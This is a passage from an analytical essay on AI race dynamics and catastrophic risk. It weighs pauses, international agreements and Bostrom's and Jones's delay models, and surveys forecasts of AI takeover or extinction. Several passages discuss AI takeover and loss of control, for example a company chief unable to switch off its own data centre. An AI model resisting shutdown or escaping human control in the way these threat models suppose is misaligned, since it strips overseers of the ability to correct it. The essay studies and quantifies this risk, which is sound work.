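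In the earlier example with risks of 20, 10 and 5 per cent, suppose that a merger halves the risks of losing control and of misuse but doubles the risk of dictatorship from 5 to 10 per cent. The chance of at least one catastrophe then falls by 8.5 points to 23.1 per cent, compared with a fall of 15.0 points if all three risks had halved. If the merger instead lowers the risk of losing control only from 20 to 15 per cent, leaves misuse unchanged and still doubles the risk of dictatorship, the overall chance falls by less than half a point. Whether that is an improvement depends on which catastrophe would be worse.

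Some proposals try to end the race without giving one country control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* recommends a project that has a monopoly on developing AGI but makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares, under an arrangement that expires after a set time. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and assurances about their sovereignty, which might reduce their fear of being dominated.

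*AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single successful project, concedes that many developers can find it harder to agree on high safety standards. A shared rule could help while leaving several companies independent. But the rule would give the regulator considerable power, especially if officials could decide which company may train the next model.

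## When would less racing leave risk unchanged or raise it?

Concentration of power is only one objection to reducing racing. Some objections imply that the benefit would be smaller than supporters expect, and others imply that the risk would rise. They also affect different parts of an estimate.

### Would a developer without rivals fail too?

Less racing would do little to lower risk if nobody can make very capable AI safe at any speed a company would consider. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), a 2026 proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that nobody knows how to align advanced AI. Automated training sets a model's billions of weights, and nobody can edit them by hand to give the model a particular goal, the way a programmer can fix a faulty line of code. Developers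 also have not solved easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into producing forbidden answers. A developer without rivals would face the same difficulties.

If this objection is right, the share of risk attributable to racing is small, perhaps close to zero. But the objection gives no reason to think the share is negative, which would mean that racing lowers risk.

The best reply is that safety research takes time. Carlsmith points out that this is true even if AI systems do most of it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that nobody knows how much research is enough, so a country that races is betting that the problem is fairly easy.

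How much extra time lowers the risk depends on how long the necessary research might take. Suppose it is equally likely to take less than a year, 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, or forever. If racing leaves only one year, the risk is 75 per cent. Ten years would lower it to 50 per cent, but two years would lower it only to about 67 per cent (assuming an even spread on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 10 years). Racing therefore accounts for a third of the risk if it shortens the time for research by nine years, and a tenth if it shortens it by one.

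Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so their pessimism is more a reason to doubt modest slowdowns than to give up on restraint.

### Would restraint hand the lead to someone worse?

Holding back could raise risk if it lets a less careful country win the race. In one of Carlsmith's examples, the chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first and 60 per cent if its rival does. If the rival will rush whatever you do, holding back adds 10 percentage points of risk and leaves the rival in charge if humanity survives.

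If both countries go slowly, however, the risk in the example is 10 per cent, so rushing when the rival would have waited adds 40 percentage points. Each country may do best to match the other, so mutual restraint can last without outside enforcement, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma.

Holding back carries less extinction risk than rushing unless the chance that the rival rushes is above 80 per cent. The threshold is lower for a government that also fears the rival's victory. If it considers a world run by its rival half as good as one it runs itself, and a shared order three quarters as good, it should hold back only if the chance that the rival rushes is below 37 per cent. Carlsmith warns that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might rush anyway and refuse any agreement.

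Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is not even in a country's own interest. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then revise two of them:

| Payoff to a country | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to supporters of racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| After the revisions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They lower the payoff when both sides race because a race makes several catastrophes more likely. They also lower the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not be able to dominate its rival. Doing so might take a much larger lead than one generation of AI, and the rival could shrink the lead by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. The winner could also lose control of its own AI, which would keep it from dominating the rival.

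They intend these numbers only to rank the outcomes. Even after the revisions, racing is never worse than holding back if the rival's choice is fixed, and it is better if the rival races. The case for restraint therefore depends on influencing the rival. If the rival is 90 per cent likely to race against a country that races, holding back is better only if it cuts that probability below 60 per cent.

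Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect restraint to influence rivals substantially, because a government that sees its opponent racing is more likely to conclude that it must race too. They also note that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen the case for restraint. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

One alternative is deterrence, in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival project to build superintelligence. This could slow both sides without requiring trust. But algorithms would keep improving, and a state that wrongly believed its rival was close to building it might fire missiles at a data centre.

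An agreement would need a way to catch cheating. Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these limits:

- No training run may use more than 10^24 computing operations, and the coalition must approve and monitor any that uses more than 10^22.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.
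- Members must restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

The first limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times as much computing as it allows. The plan depends on frontier AI needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can track. Scher and colleagues admit that there is no political will for such a deal and that the US would give up its lead under it.

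Without an agreement, a pause would gain little time. One estimate is that a US pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, half of what Lifland and colleagues estimate. A pause by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

An estimate that accounts for this objection would assume a smaller fraction of racing is removed, because only some developers slow down. It would also include a harmful side effect, and if that harm is larger than the benefit, the slowdown raises risk overall.

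### What builds up during a pause?

A pause in training new models does not by itself stop companies from buying chips or researchers from improving algorithms. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that OpenAI's stock of computing power has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, the stock would be 4.8 times as large after a two-year pause.

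If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, as in Gan's model, development would resume 2.2 times as fast as before. Ignoring further growth in computing power, a takeoff period that would have lasted 18 months would last about 8. Superintelligence would arrive later, after 32 months instead of 18, but researchers would have less than half as long to study each of the most dangerous generations of AI. Better algorithms would leave them even less time.

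In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adds that society would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems first. In an extreme case, a pause could last until dangerous models could run on consumer hardware, where governments could not control them.

He also lists political dangers. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. A pause that exempted national security could move AI development into the military. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and nobody would ever receive the benefits of superintelligence.

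Steady pacing avoids some of these problems because AI keeps advancing, but slowly enough for people to study and adapt to each generation. Plan A in *AI 2040* does this by spreading development over "maybe a decade or so", as Larsen puts it in Axios' *First look* (2026). Others want a much milder slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, as saying most signatories he knows want to slow down temporarily, to a rate still much faster than today's.

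Some of the danger remains even with pacing. Under a cap on research computing, companies would still use many chips to serve customers, and they could switch them to research if the cap ended. Lifland and colleagues call unused capacity for capabilities research "dry tinder" and worry about it more under a long international agreement than under a short domestic rule.

Given this objection, a rule's effect on risk depends on whether it stays in force. Suppose an agreement lowers the risk from 20 to 14 per cent if it lasts, but raises it to 25 per cent if it collapses. The agreement then lowers the expected risk only if its chance of lasting is above about 45 per cent. A plan for lifting the limits gradually would lower that threshold by making a collapse less likely to end in a sudden rush.

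### Does safety research need frontier models?

Slowing capabilities research could slow safety research too, because findings from weak models may not apply to stronger ones and safety researchers can use capable AI as an assistant. If safety knowledge grew only when models improved, developers would reach each level of capability with the same knowledge however long they took. Racing could then add risk only by diverting money and staff from safety.

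But researchers do learn from working longer with the same model. Suppose each generation of AI immediately provides 60 units of safety knowledge, and each month of work with it adds another 10. A developer that replaces its models every two months gains 80 units per generation, while one that replaces them every four months gains 100, or 25 per cent more. The objection is therefore a reason to lower the attributable share. Less racing would raise risk only if the extra learning prevented less harm than the longer exposure to risky models caused, which is the condition Gan derives.

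Bostrom uses the same idea to argue about when developers should slow down. He expects a "safety windfall" once they have systems capable of AGI, because researchers can then test those systems and use their help. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for a few weeks or months and fast for about another year. It then returns to a moderate pace for several years before becoming very slow. His recommendation, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly towards AGI and then be ready to pause before deploying it fully.

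Competition makes that pause difficult. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading developer spending its lead on safety, partly because such a pause ends on its own when a rival catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months. A developer with a one-month lead can't collect a windfall that takes a year unless its rivals also wait. So even someone who wants AGI soon has a reason to want less racing at the end.

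### Can competition make AI safer?

In Amodei's "race to the top", companies copy one another's safeguards, so competition could also lower risk. Suppose that haste adds 8 percentage points of risk, while competition over safety removes 3. Ending all competition would then lower risk by only 5 points. If competition over safety removed more risk than haste added, the share of risk attributable to racing would be negative, and ending competition would make a catastrophe more likely.

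However, a common speed limit could reduce haste and still leave companies free to compete for customers and staff by being safer. In the example, a limit that removed all the haste would lower the risk by the full 8 points. Rules can also strengthen competition over safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if breaking a safety agreement leaves a developer worse off than keeping it, careful developers gain an advantage over reckless ones.

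Lifland and colleagues think outside risk assessments that every company trusts could play a similar role. One company could reduce its risk a little, see whether its rivals did the same, and go further if they did. They consider this very fragile without government enforcement, because a single defector could send everyone back to racing.

Nobody has measured the two effects separately for AI. In Hill and Stein's research on proteins, competition lowered quality on balance, even though scientists also care about their reputation for good work. This makes it less plausible that racing lowers AI risk on balance, but does not rule it out, since AI companies, unlike structural biologists, can lose customers over a visible failure.

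### What does delay cost?

A delay could lower the risk from AI and still do more harm than good. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing. His calculations count only the interests of people alive today.

The simplest one compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average without it. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it raises life expectancy if:

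(1 − probability of extinction) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any probability below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

People could also wait for the technology to become safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the initial risk, p₀, at a steady rate, r. People die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it. The delay that gives them the most expected years of life is:

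delay = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, they should launch immediately. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for different assumptions:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 6.8 months |
| 20% | None | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
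| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The best delay tends to be longest when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace, because waiting achieves little if research is very slow and a long wait is unnecessary if it is very fast. For an initial risk of 75 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula gives a delay of about 13 years. Bostrom's reasoning therefore favours speed mainly for people who think the risk is fairly low or that research will hardly reduce it. However, he defines risk as the chance that everyone dies, so an estimate of the chance of AI takeover would be too high to use if some people would survive a takeover.

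The formula also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the current rate is 0.76 per cent (170,000 deaths a day among about 8.2 billion people), and that rate rises as people age. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula implies launching once the risk reaches about 19 per cent. With today's death rate, further delay is worthwhile until the risk reaches about 6 per cent.

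The best delay also depends on other assumptions. Discounting future years of life by 3 per cent a year lengthens it from 8.1 months to 2.6 years when the risk is 20 per cent. Giving more weight to the worst-off people shortens the delay, because many of them are old or ill and can't wait.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, what people want, and whether they consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges setting future generations aside and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

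Economic growth is a weaker reason to accept extinction risk than longer life, as Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, shows with two models. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024. In the first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction. Society should keep using it until:

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ extinction risk

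The right side is 10. The left side is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person. It rises as people become richer, because each extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

Suppose the annual risk of extinction from using AI is 1 per cent. If the value of extra money falls slowly as people get richer (logarithmic utility), society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would grow 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. If the value of extra money falls faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), society should stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4 per cent. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, society should not use the AI at all.

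In the second model, society faces the whole risk at once. With a coefficient of 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year rather than 2 per cent. Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1 per cent. But if fast-growing AI also halved the death rate, the limit would be 29 per cent, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra money does.

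Counting future generations does not always favour caution in this model. When Jones gives the future much more weight, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. This weakens part of Häggström's objection. But Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and he notes that many people would disagree.

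Jones also treats the risk as fixed, so his models can't show how long to wait for it to fall. Houlden (2024) adds the option of a pause, and corrected calculations from August 2025 show that pausing is best in some cases.

Bostrom and Jones both weigh the benefits of AI against its risks, which is a different question from whether developers should race. If companies did more safety work at the same speed and lowered the risk from 8 to 4 per cent, the risk would fall below Jones's 4.9 per cent limit without delaying medical progress. The lives lost to slower medical progress are an objection to long delays. They don't change the estimated fall in AI risk, but they change how much that fall is worth and can make a policy harmful overall.

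Delay can also raise the total risk of catastrophe by leaving people exposed to other dangers for longer. If those dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and superintelligence would remove them, ten years of delay adds about 2 percentage points to the total risk. That would cancel the benefit if delay lowered AI risk from 5 to 3 per cent, but would offset only a small part of it if delay lowered AI risk from 75 to 40 per cent.

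Slower AI development could raise the risk of war. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI makes governments more likely to misjudge one another, so developing it faster could make the world more stable. However, Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that rapid development leads developers to cut corners, which could cause accidents, misuse or violent conflict.

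## How uncertain are the figures?

The expected benefit of a slowdown depends on the baseline risk from AI, and published estimates of that risk range from well under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. The range partly reflects real disagreement, but also that people are answering different questions.

### Different questions behind 5, 25 and 75 per cent

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, about 15 per cent of those who could be reached. The question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" had three versions. The median answer was 5 per cent for future AI advances in general, 5 per cent for such advances within the next 100 years, and 10 per cent for people's inability to control AI. One person could not consistently give loss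 of control the higher probability, because it is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause such a disaster. Each researcher saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording probably affected the answers.

Eleven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) estimated the probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Their estimates ranged from 3 to 91.5 per cent, and the combined figure was 25 per cent. The combined figure was 14 per cent for the five members who, before joining the group, had not been heavily involved in effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.

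The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the newest survey of a large panel, from May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10 per cent of the world's people die within five years. They gave one estimate for a future in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and another for a future in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

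| Who gave the estimate | Estimate | Event | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No end date and no assumption about speed |
| 11 forecasters, 2022 | 25% | Takeover by misaligned AI | By 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first |
| The same 11 forecasters | 38% | Any existential catastrophe caused by AI | AGI arrives by 2070 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 2% | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100, with slow progress to 2030 |
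| The same panel | 10% | The same | By 2100, with rapid progress to 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 75% | Irreversible AI takeover | During an 18-month takeoff at full speed |

The 5 per cent and 75 per cent figures are compatible. If a full-speed takeoff carries a 75 per cent risk but has only a 6 per cent chance of happening, it adds 4.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

The estimates also cover different events. The expert panel would not count a takeover in which nobody died as a catastrophe, but it would count an AI-designed plague that killed a fifth of humanity, which is not a takeover. Even "irreversible takeover" is hard to define. Lifland and colleagues note that a billion deaths would be a clear sign, but might come long after governments had lost the power to intervene. An earlier sign, such as a chief executive being unable to switch off the company's own data centre,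 would be more useful but is still vague.

None of the long-run questions specifies whether racing continues, so the answers are not quite estimates of the risk if it does. Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk at 10 per cent and the chance of an effective slowdown at 30 per cent, and thinks the risk after a slowdown would be 4 per cent. The risk if racing continues must then be about 12.6 per cent.

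Estimates depend heavily on who is asked, even when the question is the same. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event about the danger. Their median answer to an adapted version of the researchers' question was about 50 per cent.

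The expert panel's two scenarios compare slow and rapid progress, which could differ for reasons other than racing. Progress could be rapid because researchers found an unexpectedly good algorithm, or slow because AI proved hard to improve. Going from 2 to 10 per cent is a multiplier of 5, which would mean an attributable share of 80 per cent if racing were the only difference between the scenarios.

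### How errors multiply

Leaving out the baseline, the simple product has three inputs: the attributable share, the fraction of racing removed and the probability that the intervention takes hold. Multiplied together, they give the expected fall in risk as a percentage of the baseline. Suppose an analyst is 90 per cent sure that each input lies between a low and a high value:

| Input | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ middle |
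|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributable share | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Fraction of racing removed | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Probability of taking hold | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 2.4 |

Each input's middle value is the square root of its low value times its high value. This assumes that the input is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, so the input is as likely to be less than half its middle value as more than double it. The product of the three middle values is about 0.8 per cent of the baseline.

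To find the range, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of each number in the last column, which gives 0.69, 1.15 and 0.90. If the inputs are independent, the spread of the product is:

√(0.69² + 1.15² + 0.90²) ≈ 1.615

The 90 per cent range runs from a fifth of the middle value to five times it (e^1.615 is about 5), or from about 0.15 to 3.9 per cent of the baseline risk. With a baseline of 20 per cent, the fall in risk is between 0.03 and 0.8 percentage points. If the baseline could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, the top of the range is 34 times the bottom, rather than 25 times.

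About half of the uncertainty in the three-part product comes from the fraction of racing that the law would remove. The top of the product's range is 25 times the bottom. Learning that fraction exactly would shrink the ratio to about 10, while learning the exact attributable share would shrink it only to about 18. With these ranges, studying how particular laws affect competition would narrow the estimate more than settling how dangerous competition is.

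The range is also lopsided, so the average, about 1.3 per cent of the baseline, is higher than the middle value. Leverage is an expected value, so the average is the right figure for it, although the true product is more likely than not to be lower than the average.

All this assumes that an error in one input says nothing about errors in the others. But an analyst who has too much faith in governments will probably overestimate both how likely a law is to pass and how much racing it will remove. These errors reinforce each other. Other errors partly cancel, as with a stricter law that is harder to pass. Correlation measures such links on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link:

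| Correlation between the inputs' logarithms | 90% range, as a share of the baseline | Top ÷ bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15–3.9% | 25 | 1.3% |
| 0.5 between every pair | 0.08–7.3% | 90 | 2.0% |
| 1 between every pair | 0.05–12% | 240 | 3.1% |
| −0.5 between racing removed and taking hold only | 0.22–2.7% | 12 | 1.0% |

The middle value is 0.8 per cent in every row. The range in the third row runs from the product of the three low values to the product of the three high values. That range is too wide unless all the errors are perfectly correlated.

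### What a sensitivity table leaves out

These ranges cover uncertainty about the inputs but assume that the formula is right. The lognormal curve gives about a 1.5 per cent chance that the attributable share is above 1, which is impossible. It also gives no chance that the share is negative, although competition might make AI safer on balance.

Experts disagree about the direction of the effect. Grace and colleagues asked researchers what rate of AI progress over five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent preferred slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. The researchers answered in 2023 and may have been thinking of AI's benefits as well as its dangers. Even so, a range that contains only positive numbers leaves out part of this disagreement.

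Gan provides several sensitivity tables, which show how the model's results change when its inputs change and help identify which assumptions matter. For example, removing the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and a common rule in the main case, 86 per cent if the full-speed risk is 50 per cent, and 83 per cent if there are five labs. But these checks change one input at a time, and changing two together could have a larger effect than changing either alone.

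Some results stay the same because of how Gan runs the checks. When he changes how quickly the benefits of extra safety spending diminish, none of the results in his one-at-a-time comparison change, because the labs' safety spending is fixed and he readjusts the productivity of safety research each time to match the same targets. But that rate would matter a great deal for a policy that made labs spend more on safety.

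The model produces no usable result for some parameter values. If safety research is half as productive as in the main case, Gan finds no equilibrium in which all three labs behave alike. The real risk in such cases might be higher or lower than in the others, so the range of reported results does not bound the possible risk.

An analyst who is unsure which model is right needs to compare several. In earlier examples, the attributable share was 100 per cent in Armstrong and colleagues' model, 84 per cent in Gan's, and 72 per cent in one of Fudenberg and Koh's. The analyst could average such estimates, weighting each by how plausible it is. For example, Gan's estimate might get a weight of 60 per cent, and the other 40 per cent might go to the view that even a developer without rivals would fail, which implies a share of zero. The weighted average is about 50 per cent, although the share is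 not 50 per cent under either view.

Bates similarly argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that average risk does not help anyone design a strategy. Bates wants funders to put more effort into finding out whether the world is high-risk or low-risk, and warns that the essay's results hold only under quite specific structural assumptions. In the example, reporting the 84 per cent and the zero separately would be more useful than the 50 per cent average.

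### When estimates agree

Averaging many estimates cancels errors only if the errors are at least partly independent. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the researchers' survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent among the human researchers. But the models have learned from overlapping text, including published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Kauk therefore does not treat the answers as independent judgements.

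The standard formula for correlated errors shows how little the number of estimates may matter. If n estimates are equally reliable and their errors have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates

With a correlation of 0.5, 241 estimates are worth only about two. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth fewer than ten.

Human forecasters share sources too. Gan's two baselines, 75 and 25 per cent, come from different organisations, but Eli Lifland co-wrote the proposals that contain the first figure and, according to the newsletter Future Matters, also wrote the summary of Samotsvety's forecasts. Most of Samotsvety's forecasters had at least read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which the group discussed section by section over several weeks. Reading such a careful report may well have improved their forecasts, but any mistake in it could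 have affected most of them.

An estimate from people who had used different evidence and methods would be better support, even if it agreed less closely.

### How accurate are such forecasts?

The best test so far comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the 172 questions that now have answers. AI achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent for the experts.

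In the same tournament, the experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at about 2 per cent, according to Rose Hadshar and the institute. The results give little reason to trust the experts more about catastrophe. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Also, people who underestimate how fast AI improves don't necessarily underestimate how dangerous it will be.

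The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, although it did not beat a simple rule that extended current trends, and no such rule is available for a first catastrophe.

Waiting would not quickly settle which forecasts are right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe this century at 10 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and a reader considers them equally likely to be right. If no catastrophe occurs by the end of the century, the reader should still give the first forecaster a 48 per cent chance of having been right.

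AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes the more basic objection that human extinction caused by AI has no reference class, meaning a set of similar cases from which to estimate its probability. An insurer, by contrast, can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, nevertheless collects reference classes and analogies that might provide a starting point, while accepting that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Choosing between them still rests largely on intuition. This is a strong reason not to base a policy on one precise probability, but a weaker reason to ignore the risk, because a government that does nothing also relies on a judgement about its size.

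People's estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is presented. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which different ways of asking college graduates about existential risk from AI produced estimates nearly a million times apart. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Presentation probably affects AI researchers' estimates too, though perhaps less.

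Expert surveys can also understate the uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation in its panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. A range based only on experts' best guesses would therefore leave out about half of the variance and be about 30 per cent too narrow.

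Conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else happens first, are even harder to check. If AI progress turns out to be rapid, no one can ever score the expert panel's forecasts for slow progress or the difference it predicted between the two scenarios. Likewise, a government that slows AI will never observe what would have happened without the slowdown.

Racing may not be the cause of the difference in forecast risk between futures with and without it. Suppose racing has no effect on risk, but attentive governments make both racing and disasters less likely. The risk is 4 per cent under attentive governments and 16 per cent under inattentive ones, and the two are equally likely. If racing continues under 20 per cent of attentive governments and 80 per cent of inattentive ones, the risk is 13.6 per cent in futures with racing and 6.4 per cent in futures without it.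 An accurate forecaster would report a gap of 7.2 percentage points, even though a policy that only stopped racing would not lower the risk.

The scenario probabilities can also be confusing. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best description of AI progress, but *Introducing LEAP*, an early report on the same panel, first presented their answers as the probability of each scenario. The institute revised the report after readers spotted the error. A forecaster who is sure that progress will fall between two scenarios might expect the panel to split evenly between them without giving each a 50 per cent chance.

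### How to report an estimate

A careful estimate for the law in the example could read: "Proposing this law lowers the chance of an irreversible AI takeover by 2040 by 0.25 percentage points on average, with a 90 per cent range of 0.03 to 0.8, compared with a future in which companies keep racing as they do now. This assumes a baseline risk of 20 per cent and independent inputs, and leaves out any harm from a failed attempt."

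The estimate should state its comparison scenario, because the same law would achieve less if companies were already going to slow down. It should also state the event and end date, since changing either could change the answer. The analyst should also report the effect of a law that is certain to take hold. The middle estimate for that is a fall of 1.3 percentage points, with a range of 0.3 to 4.8.

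The analyst should explain how they produced the range, including any correlations they assumed. If another plausible model gives a very different result, they should show that result separately, along with any chance that the policy raises the risk. Figures should be no more precise than their inputs allow. Charbel Raphael calculates a total of 38.15 per cent from Greenblatt's plans. The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are rough judgements, so they support nothing more precise than "roughly 40 per cent".

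Each input also needs a source, a date and a label showing whether it is a measurement, a model's output or somebody's judgement. For the 40 per cent in Gan's model, the entry would be "Illustrative judgement by the AI Futures Project, August 2026, about a cap on each company's risk; applied here to a 12-month pause." Readers could then see that another estimate using the same figure was not independent support.
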